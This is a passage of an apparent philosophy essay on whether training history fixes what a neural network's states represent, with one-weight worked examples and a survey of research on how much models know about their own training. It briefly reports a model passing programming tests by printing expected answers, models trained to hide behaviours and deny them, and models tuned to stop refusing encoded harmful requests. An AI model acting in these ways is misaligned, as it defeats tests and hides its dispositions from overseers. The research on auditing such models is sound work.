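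Two large networks will usually differ in thousands of ways, and the company has to keep or discard each one whole. Roloff raises the same difficulty for differential persistence in general, which selects whole individuals with nearly all their properties. Natural selection can separate traits because they recur in different combinations over many generations. A company that chooses once among a few candidates gives the winning model a function but does little to give functions to its particular states.

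Copying the weights makes the case stronger. On Millikan's definition, one thing is a copy of another if it resembles the other because of it, and would have differed if the other had differed. Copied weight files easily meet this definition. If engineers start several new runs from the winner, vary the settings and choose again, the process has variation, inheritance and differential success. If customers use a released model because it writes good programs, the company may run thousands of copies of it and retire a rival. Even a theorist who thinks functions require reproduction can then say that the copies have the function of writing good programs.

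### Functions from the method of training

Perhaps a network can have functions without undergoing selection, because something that already has a function produced it. Millikan calls such functions "derived". Her example assumes that a mechanism in a chameleon's skin has the function of producing a color that matches whatever the animal is sitting on. On a background that no ancestor ever met, the mechanism may produce a new pattern. That pattern has the function of hiding the chameleon, although selection never acted on it.

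Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* gives the exact conditions for an item to get a function from its producer. The producer must have the function of making items of this sort and a further function that it performs by first making the item. It must also have made the item in roughly the way that explains how it normally succeeds. The item then takes on the further function, without needing a population of rivals or repeated rounds of selection. For example, a mechanism for forming concepts could give a concept of democracy the function of storing information about democracies, even though no early human had encountered a democracy.

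A neural network's producer is its training method. Engineers have copied gradient descent from project to project, in preference to other methods, because it produces networks that do their tasks well. So the method plausibly has the function of fitting weights to whatever data and loss it receives, and of getting the task done through those weights. A network that learns to classify insects from their wingbeats would then have the function of classifying them, even if no earlier network did. This argument covers pre-training without requiring us to find competing circuits, but the method must already have a function. Roloff accepts that a producer without a function cannot pass one on, so the first network trained by gradient descent would not have received a function in this way.

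A derived function may also be too general to settle what a particular state is for. Shea's worry about learning to recognize a loon's song also applies to training. The training method's function of fitting weights to data covers every state in the network equally, so by itself it does not distinguish a state for tracking sorted lists from one for tracking comments about them.

Derived functions and Garson's functions can conflict when a reward is faulty. Garson and Papineau discuss drugs that release dopamine, a chemical that normally signals reward in the brain, and so strengthen the connections that lead to taking more of the drug. They hold that these connections acquire the function of getting the drug, and deny that this function derives from the normal learning system. Roloff replies that the connections still have derived functions, because the drug strengthens them in roughly the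 normal way, though in abnormal conditions.

A model can also learn from a faulty reward. Suppose it learns to pass a programming test by looking up the expected answer and printing it. On Garson's theory, the state that produces this behavior has the function of passing the test, since that is why training kept it. If the state also has a function from the training method, as Roloff's reasoning suggests, that function is to help produce working programs, and the state is failing to perform it. Garson allows one item to have conflicting functions from different processes, so a theorist could accept both, but would then need a further reason to say which function fixes the state's content.

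### Functions from designers

A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone made it for that. González de Prado and Saborido think that selected-effects theories offer an attractive account of both artifact and biological functions, since an artifact's purpose can also be an effect it was selected for. Garson presents the generalized theory as an account of biological functions only, and does not see it as a fault that the theory doesn't cover artifacts.

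The simplest argument that a whole network has a function is that networks are artifacts, and their designers want them to do certain things. This applies whether the weights came from gradient descent, selection or an engineer setting them by hand. It does less to explain content, because designers' intentions already have content, which is why Shea set design aside. Someone who only wants to explain the content of networks can take those intentions for granted, but then the networks' content derives from people's.

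The designers' purposes also rarely apply to single states. A watchmaker gives each gear a job, but nobody planned for R to exist, let alone gave it a job. One could say that R's function is to contribute whatever it contributes to the network's overall purpose. This seems reasonable for a part that a designer chose for its contribution. Whether it is reasonable for R depends on how R arose, which brings back the question about training.

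### Selected effects and by-products

A useful model also has features that accompanied its success without contributing to it, like the thumping sound hearts make when they pump blood. According to Roloff, a trait counts as selected for an effect in Millikan's theory only if the trait correlates with the effect across a set of items, some of which lack the trait, and a causal connection underlies the correlation.

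Reward learning can reinforce a habit without meeting this requirement. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. Each right answer makes the features of that answer slightly more likely, and each wrong answer makes its features less likely by the same amount. The model checks its work in 100 of the answers, and 80 of these are right, so checking gets 80 increases and 20 decreases, a net gain of 60. The model also begins 100 answers with "Certainly", and half of these are right, so that habit has no net gain.

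Imagine that the model says "Certainly" mainly when a question is easy, so that 80 of those answers are right. The word then gains 60, as much as checking does, but the answers would be just as good without it. Checking was selected for its effect, whereas the word gained only because it accompanied right answers. If raters liked the word, it would have helped to earn the reward, so it too would have been selected for its effect.

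Other by-products come from gradient descent itself. If a weight makes no difference to the loss, its gradient is zero, so under the simple update rule it keeps its random starting value indefinitely, but not because of anything it does. Training may also strengthen a feature because it depends on the same weights as a useful circuit, which makes the two hard to strengthen separately.

Researchers can test what a feature contributes by switching it off and measuring the loss. In a finished network, this shows only what the feature contributes now. To explain why it is there, they would have to repeat the test on earlier checkpoints, since a feature may have been useful early in training and become idle later, like a penguin's old adaptations for flight. They would also need to see whether training strengthened or kept the feature because of that contribution. Researchers rarely have such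 direct evidence for claims about what training selected a state for.

### Which parts of training qualify

The answer differs between parts of training. The table gives the most defensible answers under the two theories that require the item itself to have been selected.

| Part of training | If functions require copying | On Garson's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, or tuning on example answers | No | Only where circuits compete and past success explains which one prevails |
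| Rewards for the model's own answers | Yes, if a repeated behavior is a copy | Yes, for behavior that earned the reward; less clearly for the states behind it |
| A choice among checkpoints or runs | Yes, once engineers copy the winner | Yes, for differences that decided the choice |
| Wider use of a model that does well | Yes | Yes |

The entry on rewards applies to both human ratings and automatic checks if the model being trained wrote the answers. Preference tuning sometimes uses pairs of answers written by another model or a person. Training still makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable, but not because of anything the model being trained did, so this kind of tuning is closer to learning from examples.

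Behavior is easier to classify than internal states, because the gradient that makes a rewarded answer more likely changes many weights, including some that had little to do with the answer's success. A state is selected too if it helped produce the rewarded answers and if rival ways of answering that didn't use it did worse. R could meet this condition during training with automatic checks, because the model would sometimes write a slow or faulty search instead, and the programs that R helped to write would do better on the tests.

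Derived functions and designers' purposes can apply to every row. They are the safest grounds for saying that a model has a function after pre-training alone, but they apply most clearly to the whole network. A theorist who holds that pre-training gives functions to particular states has to defend the claim about competing circuits or explain how a training method's function passes to each state it produces.

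## Do networks with identical weights and different pasts differ in content?

If training gives a network's internal states their functions, two networks with identical weights could have states with different functions because the networks were trained differently. On a historical theory, those states could differ in content even though nobody could tell the networks apart by examining them. On the present-structure view, the states must have the same content if the networks also have the same surroundings and uses.

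### Swamp LLM and Lucky Pre-Training

In the revised version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply their account to two imaginary language models. Swamp LLM has never been trained, but its random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a trained model. In the other case, Lucky Pre-Training, a model is only pre-trained but happens to reach exactly the weights of a model that also had post-training. Given the same prompt, each model would calculate the same probabilities as its ordinary counterpart.

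On their account, Swamp LLM's states have no content, because they lack both the causal connection with the world and the history of selection that content requires. No text shaped Swamp LLM's weights, so nothing that people saw or wrote has affected them, and no process ever favored one of its states over another. Prompts could soon supply some of the missing causal connection. If a user pastes in a sorted list, the state R becomes active because of that list, and so carries information about it. But R still has no history of selection, so it would not be an error for R to respond to an unsorted list.

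The lucky model's weights come from human writing, so its states have the same indirect connection with the world as those of any pre-trained model. It also has whatever content pre-training alone can supply, but it lacks any content that depends on rewards for accuracy, because it never received such rewards. Suppose that a pattern of activations leads both the lucky model and its post-trained twin to name Canberra as the capital of Australia. In the twin, this pattern may represent which city is the capital, whereas in the lucky model it may represent only what people tend to write.

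Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that identical networks can differ in this way. In their 2026 post, they say that a good theory of content for neural networks should, among other things, explain how error is possible and help researchers predict the effects of intervening on a network's states. Their verdicts serve the first aim better than the second. Changing the same activation in Swamp LLM and in its trained twin would have the same results, so saying that only one of the activations has content would not improve anyone's predictions. They could reply that a model's history is a good guide to what its states do. This is true of ordinary models, but a present-structure theorist can also use history as evidence.

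A short round of later fine-tuning for accuracy could change both verdicts. It could begin to give content to Swamp LLM's states, and it could give the lucky model some of the content it lacked. If developers tune Swamp LLM and its twin on the same examples in the same order, both networks undergo the same calculations on the same numbers, so they remain identical at every step. They now share a history of selection for accuracy, and some of the difference in content between them disappears, although their behavior never differed.

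It is hard to say how much tuning this would take. A few questions about geography would not give R content, since R would persist only because the questions had nothing to do with it. States would presumably acquire content one at a time, as each helped to produce answers that training rewarded. Historical theorists who accept that Swampman can acquire thoughts soon after the lightning should have no difficulty with this. Critics will find it odd that a model's states can go from being about nothing to being about cities while its answers stay almost the same.

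### A tap and some bicycles

The question is easier to see in a network with one weight, because its whole training history fits in a few lines. The network multiplies its input x by its weight w. Its loss is half the sum of the squared errors, so the slope of the loss is the sum of (wx − y)x over the training examples, where y is the correct output. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1.

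An engineer first trains the network on records of a running tap, which gave 2 litres in 1 minute and 4 litres in 2 minutes. The slope is (w − 2) × 1 + (2w − 4) × 2, which equals 5(w − 2). Each step therefore takes the weight half of the remaining distance to 2:

0 → 1 → 1.5 → 1.75 → …

In exact arithmetic the weight would never quite reach 2, but a computer using ordinary 64-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 2 at the 54th step.

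The engineer then trains a second network on counts of bicycles and their wheels. One bicycle has 2 wheels and three bicycles have 6, so the slope is 10(w − 2). With the same learning rate, a single step takes the weight from 0 to 2.

Each network now consists of the number 2 and an instruction to multiply. It is natural to say that the first network's weight stands for litres per minute and the second's for wheels per bicycle. If the input is 5, both output 10, which would mean 10 litres in the first network and 10 wheels in the second. A theorist who thinks learning from feedback can determine content has a reason to say this, because the first weight moved toward 2 in response to how much water came out of the tap, and the second in response to how many wheels the bicycles had.

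One network took 54 training steps and the other took one, but their training runs could have been identical. Both sets of records include the pair (1, 2). If the engineer had trained each network on that pair alone, both weights would have gone from 0 to 0.2 to 0.38 and so on. Complete logs of the two runs would contain the same numbers and no reference to water or wheels. So if the networks differ in content, the relevant part of their history lies outside the training run, in the events that led someone to record a 1 and a 2.

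This fits the externalism that Cappelen and Dever defend. They suggest, for instance, that some human visual experiences may represent faces partly because our ancestors' survival depended on recognizing social cues. But a theorist still has to say which outside events help fix a state's content. Suppose a clerk labels the tap's records "bicycles" by mistake, and the engineer trains a network on them to count wheels. The weight is about the tap if the source of the numbers fixes its content, but about bicycles if the engineer's purpose does.

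A present-structure theorist can give a simpler account. Both networks double their input, and this explains every output they produce. If someone connects the bicycle network to a timer on the tap and labels its display "litres", the display shows how much water has run, and most people would not care how the network got its weight. For such a small device, it seems strained for a historical theorist to reply that the network still represents wheels and that the label merely expresses its owner's intentions. The device's present use appears to explain everything that needs explaining, and it is doubtful whether a single weight that never competed with anything was selected at all. The appeal to history is more plausible for a state like R, which training may have kept because it led to working programs.

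### Why a file copy is not a Swampman

People almost always duplicate a model by copying its file. The copy never went through training itself, but unlike Swampman, it is causally connected to the original's training through the copying. If the training on the tap had ended at 2.1 instead of 2, a copy of the file would also contain 2.1, whereas a file that contained a 2 by chance would still contain a 2. Swampman is like the chance file, because the lightning would have produced the same creature even if Davidson had broken his nose the week before.

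Historical theories have to let copies keep the content of the original, because otherwise almost no model would have content. Before a computer can run a network, it copies the weights from storage into working memory. A company that serves many customers runs many copies at once, and even the file its engineers call the original is usually a copy of numbers that were in memory when training stopped.

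A theory's wording may still cause trouble for copies. Egan gives Shea's definition of a stabilized function, on which learning gives a system S the function of producing an output if producing it contributed "through learning to S's disposition to produce" it. If S has to be the particular copy that answers a question, S has never learned anything, so it gets no function from learning. It is better to read the definition broadly enough to count the original's learning. The original's successes shaped its weights, and the copy behaves as it does because of those weights, so those successes contributed to the copy's disposition too.

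Having the same weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the same history. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory. The rounded model has slightly different weights but descends from the original, so a historical theorist can say that its states keep their content. Swamp LLM has exactly the same weights as its twin but doesn't descend from it, so on a historical theory it inherits none of the twin's content.

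A weight entered by hand can have any of several histories. An engineer who reads the 2 in the tap network's file and types it into another file has made a copy. One who measures the tap's flow with a bucket and a stopwatch, and then types 2, has designed a network for predicting the flow. If a cat walks across the keyboard and presses the 2, the result is a Swamp network.

### Verdicts on five cases

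Some theories connect content with selection without making it depend on the past. In *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, Cao proposes that a trait's function is what it is under selection pressure to do now, and that this pressure depends on facts about the present environment. In machine learning, the loss corresponds to fitness, and gradient descent pushes the network toward some settings and away from others. If the weight of the tap network slipped to 1.9 during training, the next step would move it back toward 2. The same would be true of a network that had got its weight of 2 by chance, so on Cao's proposal the two weights would have the same function.

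Cao's proposal faces a difficulty because developers usually fix a network's weights when they release it, so gradient descent no longer changes them. Cao could appeal to the pressure that gradient descent would exert if training resumed. But training could resume on the tap's records or on a count of wheels, and something has to determine which of these matters. The obvious choice is the training the network actually had, but then content depends on the past again. Cao could instead appeal to the pressure that users exert by keeping networks that serve them well, but this makes content depend on what users want.

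The table compares several theories on whether a second network with the weight 2 has the same content as the one trained on the tap. It assumes that the tap network's states have content, and that both networks now have the same surroundings, uses and pressures. In the last column, an engineer measured the tap and chose the weight to predict the flow.

| Theory | File copy | Chance match | Trained on bicycles | Trained away and back on the tap's records | Written by hand |
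|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Same | None until training selects its states | Different | Same | Perhaps the same, if design counts as selection |
| Shea | Same | None settled at first | Different | Same | Same, but borrowed from the engineer |
| Cappelen and Dever | Same | None from training | Different | Same | Probably the same, from the engineer's purpose |
| Cao | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
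| Present-structure view | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Some of these verdicts extend a theory to a case that its authors do not discuss. Shea's verdict on the handwritten weight is the most awkward. Design gives the engineer's network a task function as soon as it exists, but Shea does not count design as a source of original content, so the weight's connection with the tap depends on what the engineer was already thinking about. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that design and implementation choices may amount to a process of selection, at least to the degree that they do for other artifacts. Choosing between two candidate weights after testing them seems to qualify, but typing in a measured value seems less like selection.

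When training changes a network's weights and later restores them, the network's content is easy to judge if the same data set the weights both times. Suppose someone opens the tap wider, so that it gives 3 litres a minute, and retrains the network until its weight is 3. If the engineer returns the tap to its old position and trains on the old records, the weight goes to 2.5, then 2.25, and ends at 2 again. Every theory in the table allows that the network represents the old flow once more. But if the engineer uses the count of bicycles instead, a single step takes the weight from 3 to 2, and a historical theorist has to choose between the earlier training on the tap and the recent training on wheels. The recent training seems the better choice, because the count of wheels explains why the weight is now 2 and not 3.

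Large networks do not normally return to their old weights like this. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* reports experiments on pairs of networks that started with the same weights and learned to recognize handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned 0 to 4 first, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits. Even in the pairs whose accuracy had become almost the same, the two networks gave different answers for about 3 percent of the test images.

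Despite their internal differences, both networks retained information about the digits. New classifiers trained on each network's activations, with 500 examples of each digit, differed in accuracy by an average of only 0.09 percentage points. A present-structure theorist can therefore say that both networks represent the digits, in somewhat different ways.

### How often different pasts lead to the same weights

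Different data can lead to the same weights even when the data disagree about the world. Suppose a baker's records show that one customer bought 4 rolls and that, on another day, two customers bought 3 rolls between them. The slope of the loss is (w − 4) × 1 + (2w − 3) × 2, which is 5(w − 2), the same as for the tap. The weight again goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75 on its way to 2.

The network nevertheless performed very differently in the two pasts. It ends up predicting the tap's records perfectly. With the baker's records, it predicts 2 and 4 rolls where the correct numbers are 4 and 3, and its loss never falls below 2.5. The weight stays at 2 because the errors on the two examples pull it equally hard in opposite directions. A theory that explains content by past success accounts well for the weight in the tap network. For the baker's network, it can appeal at most to the fact that other weights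 would have done even worse.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, prove a general result about such cases. They call two data sets forgeable with zero error if any sequence of weights that training on one could produce, step by step from a given start, could also come from training on the other. Their lemma states that two such data sets can produce exactly the same set of models. The proof is short, because swapping the data leaves the whole sequence of weights unchanged, including the last. The records of the tap and the baker meet this condition as long as each step uses a whole set of records. Those of the tap and the bicycles do not, because they lead to 2 by different paths.

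Thudi and colleagues asked what it takes for a model to unlearn someone's data. Some methods count a model as having unlearned a record if training without the record could have produced the same weights. If two data sets are forgeable and only one contains the record, a model trained on that one already passes the test without being changed. Thudi and colleagues conclude that whether a model has learned from particular data depends on the process that produced it, not on its final weights. Historical theorists make a similar claim about content, but they need a further argument. A person's right to have data removed concerns what somebody did with the data, so it naturally depends on the past. It is not obvious that what a state represents also depends on the past.

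The lemma shows what would follow if two data sets were forgeable, but it does not imply that engineers will come across such pairs by accident. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) finds that exact matches from different valid data are very hard to obtain in practice. Even repeating the same training run can give slightly different weights, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding.

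*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained on the same text from different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The study covered ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. It measured the models' agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models chose the same answer 62.5 percent of the time.

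*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) uses five of the runs at each size to compare the probabilities that the models gave to the next piece of text. Up to about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probabilities to every possible next piece. Between steps 16 and 256, they became much more similar as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they learned to use context, and after that the larger models slowly became more similar again. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the models ended up less alike than they had been before training.

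These models are very small by current standards, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger ones converged again faster. But even if two large models made identical predictions, their weights could differ. One could reorder the units in a layer, rearrange the weights to match, and get the same outputs from a different set of numbers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a more striking example, in which two networks draw exactly the same picture of a skull but are radically different internally. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and the other learned the picture by gradient descent.

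A fair test of the historical view needs networks with identical weights and different pasts. For large language models, this is a thought experiment. The identical networks that exist in large numbers are copies, and the theories in the table agree about copies. An engineer could produce tiny identical networks with different pasts, such as the tap and bicycle networks, in an afternoon, but their states are so simple that few people have firm views about what they represent.

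### What a difference in content would change

Two networks with identical weights would give the same outputs for the same inputs even if they differed in content, apart from any random choice among likely words. They would get the same score on any test that compared their answers with a fixed key, and they would have the same effects on anyone who relied on them. But the difference in content could change which of their outputs count as errors.

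Williams describes one way for this to happen in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. On this approach, which comes from Shea, an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the system's disposition to produce that behavior. Suppose the tap is partly blocked and now gives only 1.5 litres a minute. For an input of 4, both one-weight networks output 8. The tap network is wrong, because the tap has given 6 litres in 4 minutes, but the bicycle network is right, because four bicycles still have 8 wheels. If someone had connected the bicycle network to the tap, a historical theorist could say that the network had made no mistake and its owner had used the wrong device.

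The lucky model and its post-trained twin could differ in the same way. Suppose they give the same answers to 100 questions. Of these answers, 90 are true, including 5 that contradict what people usually write, and the other 10 repeat popular misconceptions. If the twin's training rewarded accuracy on these subjects, the states behind its 10 false answers misrepresent the facts, so it has made 10 errors. The lucky model's training rewarded only the prediction of text. By that standard, the states behind the 10 misconceptions were correct and those behind the 5 unpopular truths were wrong, so the lucky model has made 5 errors.

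This applies to the states inside the networks, but may not apply to the sentences they output. If a model's words get their meaning from a public language, as Grindrod holds, the 10 misconceptions are false whichever model writes them, and a user who believed them would be equally misinformed by either.

A researcher could calculate both scores for both models without knowing anything about their pasts. Present-structure theorists will say to use whichever score suits the purpose, since neither is more truly the model's own. Historical theorists reply that, for each model, only one score measures failure by the standard that shaped it. The twin's misconceptions show that post-training did not fully achieve its purpose, which gives the developers a reason to look for faulty ratings or missing examples. The lucky model's misconceptions are what successful pre-training on human writing would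 produce. The same false answer therefore has a different explanation in each model, but this difference would not help anyone predict what either model will write next.

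## Can a system know its own history?

If training helps determine what a network's states are about, a network that knew nothing about its training might not know what its own states are about. The problem looks severe for networks with identical weights, because each would do exactly what the other would do in its place. But weights carry a good deal of information about how they were produced, and since 2025 researchers have found several ways to extract it.

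### The argument from duplicates

Consider again the model that happened to reach the weights of a post-trained model through pre-training alone. Suppose a user asks this lucky model and its post-trained twin whether people's ratings ever shaped their answers. The correct answer is "yes" for the twin and "no" for the lucky model. There is a simple argument that their weights cannot give them this knowledge:

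1. Networks with the same weights give the same probability to every possible answer to the same prompt.
2. If their pasts differ, a specific answer about the point of difference is false of at least one of them.
3. Nobody can know something false, so at least one of the networks does not know what it says when it gives this answer.
4. If the weights alone made the answer knowledge, both networks would know it, because they have the same weights.
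5. So the weights alone do not make the answer knowledge.

The problem remains even though models choose at random among likely words. If the weights give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, then over 100 conversations the twin would be right about 90 times and the lucky model about 10. If further training raised the probability of "yes" to 0.99 in both, the twin would improve and the lucky model would get worse by the same amount. Their success rates always add to 100 percent, so no weights could make both models reliable on this question. A vaguer answer, such as "human writing shaped my weights", would be true of both (though not of Swamp LLM, whose weights arose by chance), but it would leave out the ratings.

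The argument does not show that the twin lacks this knowledge. You presumably know what you had for breakfast, even though a duplicate of you just created by lightning, as in Davidson's story, would give the same answer and be wrong. On one common account, you know because breakfast caused your answer, and you would have answered differently if you had eaten something else. The twin could meet the same condition if ratings gave it the tendency to say "yes" and it would have said "no" without them.

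On this account, a duplicate matters only if it is a realistic possibility. In an example from Dretske's *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, Clyde's friend Harold telephones to say that he is going on vacation. Unknown to Clyde, several practical jokers like to call him and imitate Harold perfectly. According to Dretske, Clyde does not know that the caller is Harold, even though it is. If there were no jokers, most people would say that Clyde did know, although someone could still have imitated Harold. Similarly, a chance duplicate of a large language model is possible but not realistic, so on this account it does not matter.

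A sceptic will answer that the twin is merely fortunate, because it cannot check whether it is the twin or the lucky model, whose weights contain the same evidence. But Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1921 that our present memories don't exclude the possibility that the world began five minutes ago, complete with people who seem to remember an older one. Someone who denies that the twin knows its history merely because a duplicate is possible should therefore also deny that you know what you had for breakfast. Some sceptics would accept this. For everyone else, whether a model knows about its past depends on whether its reports vary with that past, which researchers can test.

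A model's knowledge of its past could come from traces that training left in its weights, from documents about the model, or from reasoning that anything with thoughts must have a certain kind of past.

### Traces that an investigator can read

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues show that a model's activations on unrelated text can reveal what it was fine-tuned on. They studied 33 models fine-tuned for a special purpose, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated passages and averaged the difference in activations across passages at each of the first five tokens. Then they translated these averages into words. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they added the averaged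 difference to a model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text much like its fine-tuning data.

To measure how useful this was, they gave the results to an AI agent that could also send each pair of models up to five prompts. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the results identified it for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

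The outside investigator, not the model, gains this knowledge, and the investigator needs the original model for comparison. The findings are also partly about the model's current preferences, not only its past. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. The method produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and an agent concluded that the fine-tuning was for "cat- and pet-centered content". The agent got full marks for finding the model's preference, but it would be wrong to infer that the training data mentioned cats. The method is also limited to narrow training. It detected little or no trace of the broad training that turns a model into a chatbot, and mixing unrelated text into narrow training removed most of the trace.

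Tests of ancestry, which concern the past more directly, rely on the order of the units in a layer. This order is arbitrary because it does not affect the network's outputs. A network that descends from another will normally have its units in the same order, but if two networks started from different random weights, there is no reason for the fifth unit in one to resemble the fifth unit in the other. Even with ten units, two unrelated networks would match in order by chance once in 3,628,800 cases, and the layers of large models have thousands of units.

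In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) applied tests of this kind to 21 models with the same architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the tests found all of them. For the Llama 2 descendants they list, the probability that unrelated models would match so closely was below 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of these descendants had been trained on a further 750 billion pieces of text. The tests would wrongly classify Swamp LLM as a relative of its trained twin, but these figures give some idea of how unlikely such a match is to arise by chance.

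These tests again inform an outside investigator, who learns whether two models had the same starting point. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they began from different random weights, even if both trained on the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs. A more recent method, from Thakur and Khoury's *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), has the same limits. It compares weights without running the models. On 45 pairs of small language models, its score perfectly separated the 21 pairs that shared ancestry from the 24 that didn't, including models that had only learned to imitate another's outputs. But the score doesn't depend on the order in which the two models are compared, so an investigator needs other records to determine which of two related models is the ancestor.

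Weights can even preserve some information about the order of the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer who recorded this order can test whether someone else's model comes from the same training run. Models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to text that came later in training. If the developer shuffled the data at random, these probabilities should correlate with the recorded order only in models from that run, except by chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of models with known training orders. In all but six cases, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million.

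This finding is compatible with an earlier one. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced some of the models in this experiment, found that training order made little difference to which passages a model could recite word for word. A slight preference for later text can be clear across many passages even if it rarely makes a model recite one. An investigator can use the newer test to confirm an existing record of the training order, but not to work out an unknown order from the weights.

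### What a model can report about its training

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) come closest to showing that a model can report its own history. They fine-tuned a small language model in six stages on questions about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a meaningless string of letters so that the model could not rely on what it had learned in pre-training, and each person appeared in only one stage. They then averaged the model's activations for the people in each stage. In a suitable projection, the six averages lay on a straight line in the order of training. Simple probes classified people as coming from the first or the last stage with about 90 percent accuracy, including people not used to train the probes.

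This showed that an investigator could recover the order of training. To test whether the model could also use this information, the researchers took a model that had gone through two stages and tuned it further to classify names by the stage they came from. It was right for 79.8 percent of the names left out of this extra tuning, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers had chosen the order of training, so these answers depended on the model's past.

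The model needed this extra tuning, though, and whether models can ever use such information without it remains unknown. A model might also confuse what it was trained on most with what it was trained on last, because when one stage lasted for 15 passes through its data instead of 5, that stage's average moved toward the recent end of the line. After 30 further passes through all the data mixed together, the probes' accuracy fell from over 90 percent to about 63 percent.

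Reports of learned behavior are harder to classify. "I recommend risky investments" describes a present disposition, while "training made me recommend risky investments" describes the past. A model could know the first without the second, just as people can know they are afraid of dogs without knowing what caused the fear.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. They used an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to a finished model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach. They made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behavior, and trained a single adapter to make every version describe its own. They then tested the adapter on 56 models that had hidden behaviors and had been trained not to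 admit to them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behavior 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool. The adapter produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of the 56 models.

These reports are mostly about present dispositions. In another test, Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to comply with encoded harmful requests. For seven of them, the adapter's reports revealed at least once that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests, but they did not mention the encoding, which was central to how the models had learned to comply. It is also unclear whether the model itself gains any knowledge. The adapter adds new weights, so it could be seen as an instrument that auditors use to read the model, or as part of a new model that is better informed about itself.

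The reports can also be false. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that introspection adapters missed some of the tested behaviors and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter detected all seven behaviors and roughly halved the rate of invented ones, but it requires the fine-tuning data. Anyone who has that data already knows a good deal about the model's past, so they mainly learn from the adapter how the model behaves now.

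Without such help, models seem to know little about themselves in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behavior in nine kinds of test, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between predictions and behavior was 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But the models' answers about capable AI agents in general predicted each model's behavior just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The most capable models were not detectably better at knowing which tendencies were their own.

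*Looking Inward* (2024) had reached a more favorable conclusion. Models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained on the same data predicted that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar also found that such training could improve a model's predictions of a particular behavior, but it changed the behavior too, so the tuned model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

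Training can give a model a behavior while making it worse at reporting that behavior. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Its compliance rate rose from 4 to 90 percent, but its average score for stating the constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. A model's account of itself may therefore omit even a current disposition that clearly came from training.

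### Documents about the model

A model can also learn about its past from what others say, as people learn where they were born. Its training text may include articles about its developer, or an operator may describe its training in a prompt. The argument from duplicates assumed that both networks receive the same prompt, so it doesn't apply when their prompts differ. If the twin's prompt accurately describes its post-training, and the lucky model's prompt accurately states that it had none, both can answer the question about ratings correctly.

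A model has a harder time working out which documents in its training data are about itself. Most text about chatbots describes other models, and nothing written before a model's training ended can describe how that training turned out. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) gives examples of the confusion this can cause. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it. Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's model Wenxin when users asked in Chinese. Such false claims actually occur, as if Dretske's jokers really did call, so the bare statement that OpenAI developed a model is weak evidence that it did.

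Later models did better. In one test in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, although none gave its exact name. Models without reasoning still seemed unclear about their identities. Developers can also teach a model its name and origin directly. Its answers then depend on its past as long as the developers tell it the truth, but they could just as easily teach it something false. Researchers had used invented documents to teach 20 of the 33 models that Minder and colleagues studied false facts about subjects such as cakes, and they could have written similar documents about the models' training.

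### Reasoning from thoughts to a past

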